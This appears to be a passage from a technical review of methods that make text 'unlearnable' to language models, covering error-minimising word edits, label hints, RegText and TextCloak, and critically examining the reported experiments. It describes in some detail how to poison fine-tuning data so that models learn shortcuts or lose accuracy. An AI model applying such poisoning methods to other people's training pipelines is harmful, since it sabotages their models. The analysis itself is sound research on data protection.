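The search can be improved with little extra computation by using the estimate only to make a shortlist. Wallace and colleagues did this when searching for short phrases that make a classifier mislabel any text they are added to. (Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews lowered one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.) For each position, they took the 20 or so words with the best estimates, measured the actual loss for each, and kept the best. They found that this greatly improved the results. Li and colleagues' search takes the highest-ranked permitted substitution without measuring its loss. Checking 20 candidates would mean running the surrogate 20 more times per text, far fewer than the runs needed to try hundreds of thousands.

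### What the search costs

Even with the estimate, the search is slow. Li and colleagues used small surrogates, with about 3.8 million parameters for classification and 2.5 million for question answering. They also used only a small part of two of their datasets, taking 3,200 articles from AG-News, which contains news articles in four categories, and 1,000 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages. One set of edits took around 4 hours for AG-News and more than 10 hours for SQuAD on a single RTX 3080 graphics card, and the full procedure needs several sets.

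These times exclude the similarity test, which Li and colleagues dropped for both datasets because it slowed the search too much. They argued that changing one word is unlikely to alter the meaning of a longer text. That is often true, but one word can still reverse a headline or change a fact in a passage.

The search took about 4.5 seconds per news article and at least 36 seconds per question-answer pair. Huang and colleagues' method took about 0.03 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, although on different hardware. Much of the time for text may go into sorting the scores, since a passage of 100 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 give three million combinations to rank.

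Ebrahimi and colleagues report that the full AG-News training set has 120,000 articles, so producing a single set of edits for all of it would take about six days at this speed. SQuAD, with more than 100,000 question-answer pairs, would take about six weeks.

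## What did the first experiments on text show?

In 2023, Li and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to make text unlearnable. They chose three tasks that resemble what a company might do with people's posts: classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable (SST2), sorting news articles into four topics (AG-News) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD).

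The surrogate for the reviews and the news was an LSTM, a small network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The surrogate for SQuAD was BiDAF, a 2016 question-answering model that also contains LSTMs. The answer to a SQuAD question is always a phrase from the passage, so BiDAF estimates, for each word, the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. The loss is the sum of the errors in the two estimates.

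After changing one word in each text, Li and colleagues trained new networks on the edited texts and tracked their performance on clean test data. These networks were the same kind as the surrogate, so the experiment did not test whether the edited words work against other architectures. Li and colleagues show the results only as curves, without final accuracies, so it is hard to say how large the effect was.

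### Edits made on an untrained network

Li and colleagues kept the edits from every round of the alternating search and tested each set separately. They computed three sets for AG-News, after 0, 30 and 60 training steps. They computed two for SST2, after 0 and 30 steps, and two for SQuAD, after 0 and 10.

The edits computed at step 0, on a network with random parameters, made the text unlearnable on all three tasks. On SST2 and AG-News they worked better than the final edits. Li and colleagues concluded that a single search on an untrained network could replace the alternation. Van Vlijmen's group had conjectured something similar for images.

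However, the comparison covers only very short training, because the procedure stopped early and no surrogate trained for more than 60 steps before its last search. A little training did not help, but more might have.

### What the edits had in common

To find out why the earliest edits worked so well, Li and colleagues measured how much the sets of replacement words for different labels overlapped. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two sets share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If positive and negative reviews each received ten different words and shared five of them, the similarity would be 5/15, or 0.33. They also counted how many of each label's edits used one of its five most common replacement words.

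| Dataset | Surrogate's training steps | Overlap between labels | Share of edits using the label's top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0 | 0 | 60% (negative), 87% (positive) |
| SST2 | 30 | 0.36 | 73% (negative), 69% (positive) |
| AG-News | 0 | 0 | 91–100%, depending on the topic |
| AG-News | 30 | 0.08 | 88–100% |
| AG-News | 60 | 0.12 | 90–100% |

(The printed formula adds up the similarities for all pairs of labels without dividing, so the AG-News figures may be totals for six pairs.)

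In the edits from the untrained network, each replacement word appeared under only one label, so any one of these words was enough to predict the label. In the later sets, some words appeared under more than one label, which made them less reliable predictors.

Li and colleagues do not explain why an untrained network would separate the words so cleanly, but the gradient suggests a reason. Let z be the classifier's score for "positive" and p the probability it gives that label. The gradient of the loss with respect to z is p − 1 for a positive review and p for a negative one. An untrained classifier gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so these gradients are about −0.5 and +0.5. The search therefore looks for the word that raises z most in a positive review and the word that lowers z most in a negative one. If a random network responds to a word in much the same way whatever the surrounding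 text, one ranking of the vocabulary works for every review. Positive reviews get words from the top and negative reviews get words from the bottom, regardless of meaning.

The edits also tended to fall near the end of the text, probably because an LSTM's final summary depends most on the last words it processes.

The similarity test, which only the SST2 edits had to pass, worked against this pattern. Each replacement had to resemble the word it replaced, so different reviews needed different words. This may be why the top five words cover less of SST2 than of AG-News. Li and colleagues note that a stricter threshold would spread the edits over more words. Preserving the meaning of each word tends to break up the shortcut that makes the edits effective.

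On SQuAD, every edit was within one word of the answer, and five words accounted for 98% of the 1,000 edits. A model can answer such training examples correctly by finding one of these words and copying the phrase beside it, without understanding the question.

*SoK* classifies this method as sample-wise because the search runs separately for each text. But the edits that worked best were close to class-wise noise, using a handful of words for each label.

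### Label hints and answer hints

Since ordinary users could not run the search, Li and colleagues turned their findings into two rules that anyone can apply by hand. The first adds a symbol, called a *label hint*, to every text with a certain label. The second places a symbol, called an *answer hint*, around the answer in a passage.

In their SST2 examples, the hint replaces the final full stop. A positive review ends in "!" and a negative one in "@", so "This isn't a new idea." becomes "This isn't a new idea@". This leaves the wording intact, unlike the edits from the word search. Zhao and colleagues later applied that search to reasoning and exam questions, and had three people and three language models score how free the text was of signs of tampering, on a scale from 1 to 3. They report an average of 2.25 for the edited questions and 2.92 for the originals.

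Li and colleagues tested the hints on two pretrained language models, BERT (110 million parameters) for the reviews and RoBERTa (125 million) for SQuAD. Both are far larger than the surrogates but less than a thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Both did badly on clean test data after fine-tuning on texts with hints. The label hint worked whether it was placed at the beginning, middle or end of a review.

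They then protected a single class. They inserted the letter "a" into every AG-News article labelled "World", left the other three topics unchanged and fine-tuned BERT on the result. On clean test articles, its accuracy was 93% for the other topics but 1.5% for "World", far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Every "World" article in training had contained the inserted letter, so BERT learned to assign articles without it to the other topics. News articles already contain the word "a" many times, so BERT presumably detected that the inserted letter was out of place. Huang and colleagues had seen the same effect when they protected only the pictures of birds.

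### When only some texts carry hints

Li and colleagues put hints in between 80% and 95% of the texts, so their experiments do not support the claim in their abstract that the hints work "even if only a small proportion of users" adopt them. They trained a model on the remaining clean texts, then added the other texts with or without hints, and measured how much the test score changed.

| Dataset | Share of texts added | Change when the added texts are unaltered | Change when they carry hints |
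|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95% | +6 points | +1 point |
| SST2 | 90% | +4 points | +1 point |
| SST2 | 80% | +2 points | 0 |
| SQuAD | 80% | +12 points | −9 points |

On SST2, the hinted reviews were nearly useless for training, but BERT came within six points of its full score after fine-tuning on only 5% of the reviews. A pretrained model needs few examples to learn this task, so withholding most of the reviews lowers its score only a little.

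The SQuAD result is more striking, because the hinted passages made the model worse. RoBERTa presumably learned to look for the symbol and so did poorly on test passages without one. A trainer who spotted the symbol could avoid this by discarding the hinted passages, but would still not gain the 12 points that unaltered passages would have added.

If only a few users add hints, each can hope at most that a model will learn little from her own texts, as with image collections that are only partly protected.

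### The "unlearnable state"

According to Li and colleagues, the model first learns to use the hint as a shortcut for predicting the label. Once its predictions are nearly certain, the gradients on hinted texts are close to zero and the parameters stop changing. They call this an *unlearnable state*.

Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradients while fine-tuning BERT on hinted SST2 reviews. The gradients vanished after about 250 steps. When they trained an LSTM from scratch on the edits from the untrained network, the gradients were almost zero from the beginning. They suggest that a randomly initialised network picks up such patterns easily, while BERT first has to overcome what it learned in pretraining.

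This fits the idea that the two explanations of the image noise describe successive stages of training, and the finding that pretrained image networks are harder to mislead than randomly initialised ones.

Li and colleagues go further and say that a model in this state cannot leak information about the data, because it no longer updates. But BERT did update during the first 250 steps, and some of what it learned then could have come from the wording of the reviews. With batches of 32, for instance, it would have processed 8,000 reviews in those steps. Retraining the last layer of image networks had often revealed useful features of this kind, but Li and colleagues did not run a similar test on BERT. Small gradients also occur when a model fits clean training data very well, so they are not specific to protected data.

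### Using hints in practice

The optimisation helped Li and colleagues discover the shortcut, but the hints work without it. The owner of a review can put "@" at the end without computing a gradient, but still needs to know the label. Hints have several other weaknesses as a way to protect personal data.

Users have to agree on the symbols. If half of them mark favourable reviews with "!" and the other half mark unfavourable ones with it, the symbol predicts nothing. Users also have to know which labels the trainer will use. A reviewer knows whether she liked the film, but her review could also help to train a model that predicts age or political affiliation, and her "!" would not prevent that. Answer hints are even harder for an ordinary writer to use, because the writer would have to mark the answers before anyone has asked the questions. The hints suit a publisher whose questions and answers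 are already written.

If users do agree on a hint, the hint itself reveals the label. For example, if supporters of one party all added the same symbol to their posts, anyone who knew the convention could identify them without a model. Such a hint doesn't help an owner who wants to keep the label private.

The tests also assume that the texts the company later classifies have no hints. That makes sense for face recognition, where a camera takes a new picture without noise. But a company that trains on posts from a website will often apply its model to later posts from the same site. If users kept adding hints, their new posts would contain the clue the model had learned, and it would classify them correctly.

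The hints are easy to remove. A trainer who knows the symbol can delete it from every text with find-and-replace, and deleting all punctuation would remove "!" and "@" even if the trainer didn't know about the hints. Zhao and colleagues expect trainers to try removing punctuation as a countermeasure. A trainer who has the labels can also count how often each symbol occurs with each label, and a symbol that appears in the same odd place in every "World" article would stand out.

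Li and colleagues name removal as their main concern, but they discuss only *debiasing*, meaning techniques that stop models from relying on misleading features. They argue that most of these remove a whole concept, such as gender, from the embeddings, and that others need to know in advance which bias to look for. Some of the latter, they add, discard biased examples rather than identify the offending symbol. They may be right about debiasing research, but a trainer needs only ordinary text cleaning to remove a punctuation mark. They call for patterns more complicated than inserted symbols or replaced words, and *Syntax-Oriented Shortcut* (2026) proposes a syntactic one.

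### Attempts to repeat the results

Later papers have retested the edited words, but those by Java, Zhao and their colleagues did not test the hints, the more promising half of the work. *SoK* reported its own experiment on text in 2026, using a different method.

Java and colleagues generated new word edits as a baseline for their own method, but the search was so slow that they edited only 3,200 of the 96,000 AG-News articles in their training set, about 3%. They trained models on the edited and unedited articles together. In most cases these models did about as well as models trained only on unedited articles, as expected when 97% of the data are clean. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the edits would affect a fully protected dataset.

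Zhao and colleagues tested the word edits on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where they did about as little harm as randomly chosen words. They also note that instruction following and open-ended reasoning have no fixed set of classes. These tasks, now the main reason for fine-tuning a large language model, therefore have no labels for the edits to hint at.

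## Does error-minimising text stop large language models its maker cannot see?

The 2023 word-search method changed one word per text and worked against small networks of the same kind as its surrogate. Two groups have since fine-tuned large language models on texts edited this way, and neither found useful protection. But one group edited too few texts to tell whether the edits protect them, and the other did not test the kind of task the edits were designed for.

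### A test with few edited texts

Java and colleagues fine-tuned five open language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini, a small version of GPT-4o whose parameters OpenAI keeps private. The texts were IMDb film reviews, AG-News articles and a collection called Polarity. Polarity mixes ten tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, and tests the models on other tasks of the same sort.

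Only some of the texts in each dataset had error-minimising edits. The last column compares each model's test score with its score after fine-tuning on entirely unedited text.

| Dataset | Texts edited | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 500 of 22,500 (2%) | −0.3 to +0.4 |
| AG-News | 3,200 of 96,000 (3%) | −2.2 to +11.0 for five models, −25.8 for GPT-4o-mini |
| Polarity | about 4,000 of 8,778 (46%) | −0.8 to −4.6 |

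The IMDb result would look the same whether or not the edits work, because the models could learn from the 22,000 clean reviews even if the 500 edited ones taught them nothing. Comparing a model fine-tuned on only the 3,200 edited articles with one fine-tuned on the same articles unedited would have been a better test and taken almost no extra work.

Polarity is more informative because nearly half the texts carried edits. All six models did worse than after clean fine-tuning, by a little over two points on average. The edits may have had a weak protective effect, or any odd words in the training data might have done the same. As a check, Java and colleagues inserted randomly chosen words into about 85% of the Polarity texts. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean fine-tuning, 28.5 with error-minimising edits and 20.3 with random words. The instruction-tuned version gained 7.3, 2.7 and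 2.9 points respectively. These results give no sign that the optimisation added anything, though the comparison is uneven because the random words were in more of the texts.

### The exception in the table

GPT-4o-mini classified 77.9% of the AG-News test articles correctly before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 98.0% after fine-tuning on clean articles, but 72.2% after fine-tuning with edits in 3% of the articles, 5.7 points lower than with no fine-tuning. Java and colleagues write that the edits never reduce accuracy as much as their own method, RegText, which inserts rare words associated with each label. In this case, however, the edits reduced accuracy by 11 points more than RegText did.

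The exception matters because GPT-4o-mini is the only fully black-box model in the study. If the effect is real, 3,200 edited articles had more influence than 92,800 clean ones. That is hard to believe, since the same model lost less than one point on Polarity, where the share of edited texts was 14 times as large. A faulty run seems more likely. The study reports the spread across repeated runs for RegText but not for the edits. The instruction-following Llama, by contrast, rose from 80% after clean fine-tuning to 91% with the edits, which are very unlikely to have helped it. The GPT-4o-mini run is still worth repeating, because a real effect of that size would be the best result reported for this method.

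### A test with every text edited

In the *TextCloak* paper, Zhao and colleagues applied the edits to all the training texts for six tasks, most of which had about 1,200 texts. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and averaged the results of three runs.

They also included a control. Any change to a training text might lower the score simply by making the text messier, so a method has to beat changes that nobody optimised. For the control they added five tokens, drawn at random from a model's vocabulary, to the start or the end of each text. The figures are percentages of correct answers on clean test questions:

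| Task | Before fine-tuning | Clean text | Error-minimising edits | Random tokens at start | Random tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
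| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

Fine-tuning on clean text raised the average by 11.1 points. Fine-tuning on edited text still raised it by 9.2, so a trainer would lose about a sixth of the benefit. Random tokens at the end of the text reduced the benefit by about a quarter.

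The edits beat both controls on only two tasks, each time by half a point. On MMLU-Pro the scores varied by about three points from run to run, so a half-point difference is well within that variation. On RACE they varied much less and the half point may be real, but it is too small to protect anybody. The 3.1-point drop on HumanEval amounts to a single problem, because that test has only 32.

MedQA is the only task on which training on the edited questions did not improve the model, which scored 63.6% before and 63.4% after. But clean fine-tuning added less than four points, and the random tokens also removed that gain.

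A second error-minimising method, designed for captioned images, did no better. It inserts a short optimised phrase, and the averages were 67.6% with three-token phrases and 67.1% with five-token phrases.

This test is much better than the first, but three things may have made the edits look less effective. Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the word search to tasks it was not built for, and they had little reason to get the best out of it because they had designed a competing method. Their control also added five tokens, whereas they describe the search as replacing one, so replacing one token at random would have been a fairer control.

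The third concerns where the edits could go. In the 2023 experiment on questions about Wikipedia passages, every edit fell within one word of the answer, which is presumably why the edits worked. In the four multiple-choice tasks, Zhao and colleagues left the answer options untouched to keep them the same in clean and protected text. If they applied the same rule to the word search, the search could not put a marker beside the right option.

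### Other models and erratic scores

An owner cannot choose the trainer's model, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned eight other models on the protected texts, four for each task. In 17 of the 24 combinations, the error-minimising edits moved the score less than three points from the clean result, sometimes up and sometimes down. In several of the other seven, the score changed a great deal. The table shows some of these, along with two combinations in which random tokens had a larger effect than the error-minimising edits.

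| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Clean text | Error-minimising edits | Random tokens at start | Random tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 46.6 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| RACE, Phi-4 | 11.2 | 66.9 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| HumanEval, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 78.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 57.0 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 54.1 | 51.2 |
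| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B | 44.5 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 12.3 |

With the edits, Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 20 points higher on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3-4B scored 41 points lower at programming, but the edits probably had little to do with either change. Random tokens at the start of the text produced exactly the same drop in programming, from 25 correct programs to 12. Random tokens at the end brought Qwen3-14B down to 12.3% on MMLU-Pro, a collapse they would not be expected to cause.

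For every model except Qwen3-8B, each programming score appears to come from a single run. With 32 problems, a single run can score only a multiple of 3.125%, and the other models' scores are all exact multiples. The Qwen3-8B scores in the first table often fall between these multiples, as expected for averages of three runs.

Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 answered only 11.2% of the RACE questions correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25%. A model of its size should not do worse than chance on school reading tests, so it probably gave answers in a format that the scoring program did not accept. Much of its gain from fine-tuning would then come from learning the expected format, which it may learn better in some runs than in others. Random tokens, both error-minimising methods and RegText all raised its RACE score 6 to 16 points above the clean result, which suggests that the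 clean run was the unusual one.

The most favourable result for the edits is Qwen3-4B's score on the medical questions, which ended slightly below its starting point and lower than with either kind of random token. The test has 1,273 questions, so luck in the choice of questions would not easily explain the gap. But this is only one favourable result among 24, and it looks like it comes from one run.

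### A low loss may not need a shortcut

Error-minimising edits are based on the assumption that a model with a low training loss must be relying on the edit. Zhao and colleagues object that a pretrained model may reach a low loss using knowledge and reasoning it already has, and still answer clean questions well. For this reason, *TextCloak* trains a language model to rewrite texts and rewards it for the errors that a surrogate model later makes on clean data, rather than for a low training loss.

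Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from images, where networks pretrained on ImageNet learned a good deal despite the noise. Li and colleagues, who developed BAIT, also varied the pretraining data. Their results show that pretraining clearly matters, but it is less clear how. With error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 28% accuracy after pretraining on photographs of house numbers and 49% after pretraining on CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble those in CIFAR-10. This suggests that more relevant knowledge weakens the protection more, but on CIFAR-100 the order was reversed, with 63% after pretraining on house numbers and 34% after pretraining on CIFAR-10.

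The results for Qwen3-8B don't fit the simple version of the explanation either. If prior knowledge makes the edits ineffective, they should do the most harm where the model has the least of it. Mathematics had the lowest starting score, 20.7%, but the edits removed only 0.2 of the 17.8 points that fine-tuning added. On the medical exams, where the model started at 63.6%, they removed the whole gain from fine-tuning.

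A variant of the explanation fits better. A few hundred or a thousand examples cannot teach a large model much mathematics, so it may mainly learn the expected form of the answer. All the protection methods in the test left the answers unchanged, so the edited texts would have taught that form as well as the clean ones did. This would also explain why the edits and the random tokens had about equally little effect. Nobody has checked this directly, but a researcher could first fine-tune the model on unrelated questions with the same answer format, and then measure what the protected texts add.

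How people fine-tune large models may also help the trainer. Java and colleagues froze the open models' original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, a common way to save memory. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, freezing the early pretrained layers weakened the noise considerably. Whether freezing also weakens the noise in text is an open question.

### Answers without a class

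Zhao and colleagues blame the failure mainly on the lack of fixed classes in reasoning and instruction following. Each mathematics problem has its own answer, so there is no class of problems that a word could mark.

The argument is sound for mathematics and programming, but the other four tasks are multiple choice. If the correct response begins with a letter, those letters act as a small set of labels, and a word for each letter would make a workable shortcut. The edits failed on these tasks too, lowering the score on the science questions by only half a point. So the lack of labels cannot be the whole explanation, unless the search missed an available shortcut. A shortcut also does not always need a class. The 2023 edits to passages worked by marking the position of the answer, and an open-ended task can offer the same clue when the answer is in the text.

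### Reading through small changes

Large language models handle misspellings and paraphrases well, so they may simply recover the meaning of an edited text. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, tested two older methods that make small changes to words. Both come from research on misleading trained models, so they are closer to error-maximising than to error-minimising. Zhang and Sun fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on four sets of factual questions, and another language model judged the answers:

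| Questions | Unaltered text | First method (BAE) | Second method (Seq2Sick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.4% | 62.0% | 61.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.0% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| FreshQA | 39.7% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| SimpleQuestions | 55.3% | 56.5% | 50.2% |

The average loss was under one point for BAE and under three for Seq2Sick. Zhang and Sun conclude that a text can be visibly damaged without harming what a model learns from it.

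This is good evidence against edits that work by obscuring the meaning. It is weaker evidence against error-minimising edits, because a shortcut does not have to hide anything. The symbol "@" at the end of a review leaves every word readable, and BERT still learned the symbol instead of the sentiment. Even a model that understands an edited text perfectly may rely on the edit if that is an easier way to predict the answer. The shortcut would fail on a model that could use the real content just as easily, which again depends on pretraining.

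### Gradients from the wrong model

The surrogate models used in 2023 had fewer than four million parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B has about two thousand times as many. Java and colleagues note that the search needs the model's parameters and becomes impractical for models with billions of them. The word that works best on a small LSTM may have no particular effect on Llama, which also splits text into tokens differently.

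The image results offer partial support. When Li and colleagues computed error-minimising noise on a pretrained network instead of an untrained one, accuracy fell by about ten points on CIFAR-100, to 45.2%, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. The better-matched surrogate therefore helped on CIFAR-100 but did not restore the protection.

A mismatch between the surrogate and the trainer's model may not be decisive for text. The most effective edits of 2023 came from an untrained network, and the label hints that worked against BERT were made without its gradients. If a word reliably goes with a label, it should not matter which model picked the word. A direct test would compute the edits on the same model that the trainer then fine-tunes. If the edits failed even there, the choice of surrogate would not explain the failure.

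Zhao and colleagues have run a test of that kind with their method for pictures with text, which adds noise to the picture and a short phrase to the question. Because a pretrained model could ignore the phrase, they add a second objective, which is for the phrase and the noise to draw *attention* from the tokens in the answer. Attention is the set of weights a language model places on earlier tokens when it produces the next one.

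There is a proven lower bound on how much the fine-tuned model's attention changes when the inserted phrase is removed. The loss is zero when the answer attends evenly to the phrase and to nothing else. If the model's loss on a protected example is at most η, its attention on the clean version must differ by at least 1 − √(η/2), on a scale from 0 to 1. For η = 0.02, the difference is at least 0.9. The model must therefore attend to other things once the phrase is gone, but its answer may still be right. The bound also applies only if the trainer's model has learned to attend to the phrase, and the owner can ensure that only for a surrogate model.

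Zhao and colleagues report lower accuracy on clean questions whether the trainer's model was the same as the surrogate or came from a different family. For the different-family case, they used two surrogates together and tested five other models. This is the most encouraging result for error-minimising methods on large models. But the pictures also carried noise, so an owner of plain text cannot tell from this result how well the phrase would work alone.

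### What remains untested

There is fairly good evidence that error-minimising word edits do not protect exam questions, mathematics and programming text from large language models. The experiment covered nine models and edited every training text, and random tokens had as much effect as the error-minimising edits. Better edits might exist, since the search method was adapted from an existing one, but nobody has produced them.

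The edits were designed for classification, but Java and colleagues tested it with 2%, 3% and 46% of the texts edited, so their results cannot show that large models resist such edits. RegText suggests that large models do learn shortcuts tied to a label. After fine-tuning on AG-News articles with one inserted word per topic, Llama 3.1 8B classified 38% of clean articles correctly, compared with 91% after fine-tuning on clean articles. An error-minimising search that edited every article might find similar words.

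The label hints also remain untested on large models. A survey by Li and colleagues states that the 2023 patterns keep text unlearnable for unknown models, but the only pretrained models in the supporting evidence were BERT and RoBERTa. The largest open model trained on the word edits has 20 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

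## What can replace the model's gradient when protecting text?

The error-minimising word search uses a surrogate's gradient to estimate which word will lower the loss, and its edits barely hindered large language models. Other methods replace the gradient with word counts, trial runs of fine-tuning, or behaviours that models learn in safety training. They can do more damage to the trainer's model, though some are no longer designed to make the training loss low.

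### Counting words

RegText, the method of Java and colleagues, needs no surrogate. It ranks the words in a dataset by how closely they go with each label, then inserts the top-ranked words into texts with that label. The score of a word w for a label y is

score(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y)³ / (p(w) · p(y)) ] − 2 log₂(1 + F_w)

Here p(w, y) is the fraction of all words in the dataset that are w and appear in a text with label y. p(w) is the fraction that are w, p(y) is the fraction that appear in texts with label y, and F_w is the number of times w occurs. The first term is a form of *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Cubing p(w, y) corrects a bias towards words that occur only once. The second term penalises common words.

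The aim is to find words like "Nolan", the name of a director whose films get good reviews. The name tends to appear with praise but isn't praise itself, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes. Words like "good" don't fit because they do express praise, and words like "movie" don't fit because they are unrelated to whether a review is positive.

Suppose a collection of reviews has a million words, half of them in favourable reviews. With invented counts, the scores for the label "favourable" are:

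| Word | Occurrences | In favourable reviews | First term | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a director's name | 40 | 40 | −28.2 | 10.7 | −38.9 |
| "good" | 2,000 | 1,400 | −18.5 | 21.9 | −40.4 |
| a word used once | 1 | 1 | −38.9 | 2.0 | −40.9 |
| "movie" | 10,000 | 5,000 | −15.3 | 26.6 | −41.9 |

Only the order of the scores matters, and the director's name scores highest. The reason is a little different from the one Java and colleagues give. With these settings, the penalty almost exactly cancels the advantage that the cube gives to common words. For any word that occurs more than a few times, the score depends almost entirely on the share of its occurrences that fall under the label. Among names that occur only in favourable reviews, one that occurred 400 times would score slightly higher than one that occurred 40 times. Rare words usually score highest because they are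 more likely to occur under only one label.

The words that RegText chose look like this. In the samples that Java and colleagues published, it added "karzai" to world news, "piston" to sport, "boll" to an unfavourable film review and "edie" to a favourable one. A 25-word article on Formula One now says that Bernie Ecclestone "launched a stinging attack piston on Silverstone". RegText inserts up to ten such words per text at random positions and deletes nothing. (The stated rate is 1% of a text's words, which would round down to none in a 25-word article. The samples suggest 10%.)

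Java and colleagues argue that rare words work because they carry more information and so produce larger gradients. They trained a small LSTM on reviews and tweets and found that more common words had smaller total gradients. But RegText inserts each topic's word into nearly all of that topic's roughly 24,000 AG-News articles, which makes a once-rare word like "karzai" one of the most common in the dataset. The inserted words more likely work because they reveal the label, as the "@" at the end of a review did in 2023. One could test whether the ranking matters by inserting an arbitrary word for each label and comparing the results with RegText's.

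### How well RegText works

Java and colleagues tested six models on three datasets. These are some of the scores on clean test data, in per cent:

| Dataset and model | Before fine-tuning | Clean text | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, GPT-4o-mini | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| IMDb, Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.7 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| IMDb, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 |
| AG-News, GPT-4o-mini | 77.9 | 98.0 | 83.5 |
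| AG-News, Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 92.0 | 53.0 |
| Polarity, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.6 | 65.8 | 51.0 |
| Polarity, Mistral 7B | 15.4 | 66.1 | 57.9 |

After fine-tuning on IMDb text protected with RegText, GPT-4o-mini scored 4.1 points lower than before, whereas clean fine-tuning raised its score by 6.2 points. RegText left the model worse than clean fine-tuning did in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, and worse than before any fine-tuning in nine of them. Accuracy on the protected training texts was at or near 100% for IMDb and AG-News.

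Part of RegText's effect comes from inserting words of any kind. On Polarity, Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean text, 12.5 with RegText, and 20.3 with random words in the same places. Random words account for more than half of the reduction. They account for a smaller share with the instruction-tuned version, which gained 2.9 points with random words but lost 7.5 with RegText.

A trainer can recover some of the lost performance by altering the text. When Java and colleagues swapped in synonyms, added misspellings and inserted or substituted similar words, Llama's gain on Polarity rose from 12.5 to 18.5 points, compared with 29.4 points for clean text altered the same way. Putting four clean examples in the prompt raised the original model's score from 33.6% to 58.8%. With the same examples, the model fine-tuned on RegText data scored about 16 points lower than the original model.

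A trainer who knows the method can get around the protection more easily. As with the label hints of 2023, counting words by label exposes the inserted ones. RegText's own ranking should also put them at or near the top, so the trainer can find and delete them.

RegText also depends on labels, and most text has none. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to their six tasks, mostly exam questions, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.8 points on average, compared with 2.7 points for random tokens at the end of the text.

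### Measuring the damage

TextCloak judges each rewritten text by what happens to a model that learns from it. The rewriter is a language model that starts as Llama 3 8B, and the surrogate is Qwen3-8B. One round of training works as follows:

1. The rewriter receives a batch of questions and answers and produces four different versions of the batch. It may change the questions but not the answers.
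2. A fresh copy of the surrogate takes one fine-tuning step on each version.
3. Each copy then answers eight clean questions from outside the batch. The higher its loss on these, the higher the reward for that version.
4. A version loses reward if it strays too far from the original meaning or reads less naturally than the original.
5. The rewriter's parameters change so that it becomes more likely to produce versions like the best of the four.

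For the fourth step, one small model compares the meanings and scores their similarity, and GPT-2, an older language model, measures how predictable the wording is. Both scores have a threshold of 0.9, and the penalty is the amount by which a version falls short. The fifth step uses *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model according to rewards instead of correct answers. Each version's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is an invented group in which every version reads naturally:

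| Version | Loss on clean questions | Similarity to original | Reward | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.2 | +1.63 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9 | −0.82 |

Version B does the most damage but loses 0.3 for changing the meaning, so the rewriter learns from A instead.

This avoids the main obstacle of the word search. The owner never needs a gradient with respect to a word, because the rewriter produces ordinary sentences and the reward is a single number. Fine-tuning the surrogate still uses gradients, but only to update its parameters.

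TextCloak's reward counts only the loss on other, clean texts, not the loss on the altered text, so the method is no longer error-minimising. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on pictures with text, describe error minimisation as a tractable substitute for raising the loss on clean data.

### What TextCloak achieves

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the same model as the surrogate:

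| Task | Before fine-tuning | Clean text | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 51.7 |

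The average fell by 17.7 points, while no older method lowered it by more than three. But school science and medical exams account for three quarters of the fall. The trainer still got most of the benefit of fine-tuning in mathematics and more than half of it in reading comprehension.

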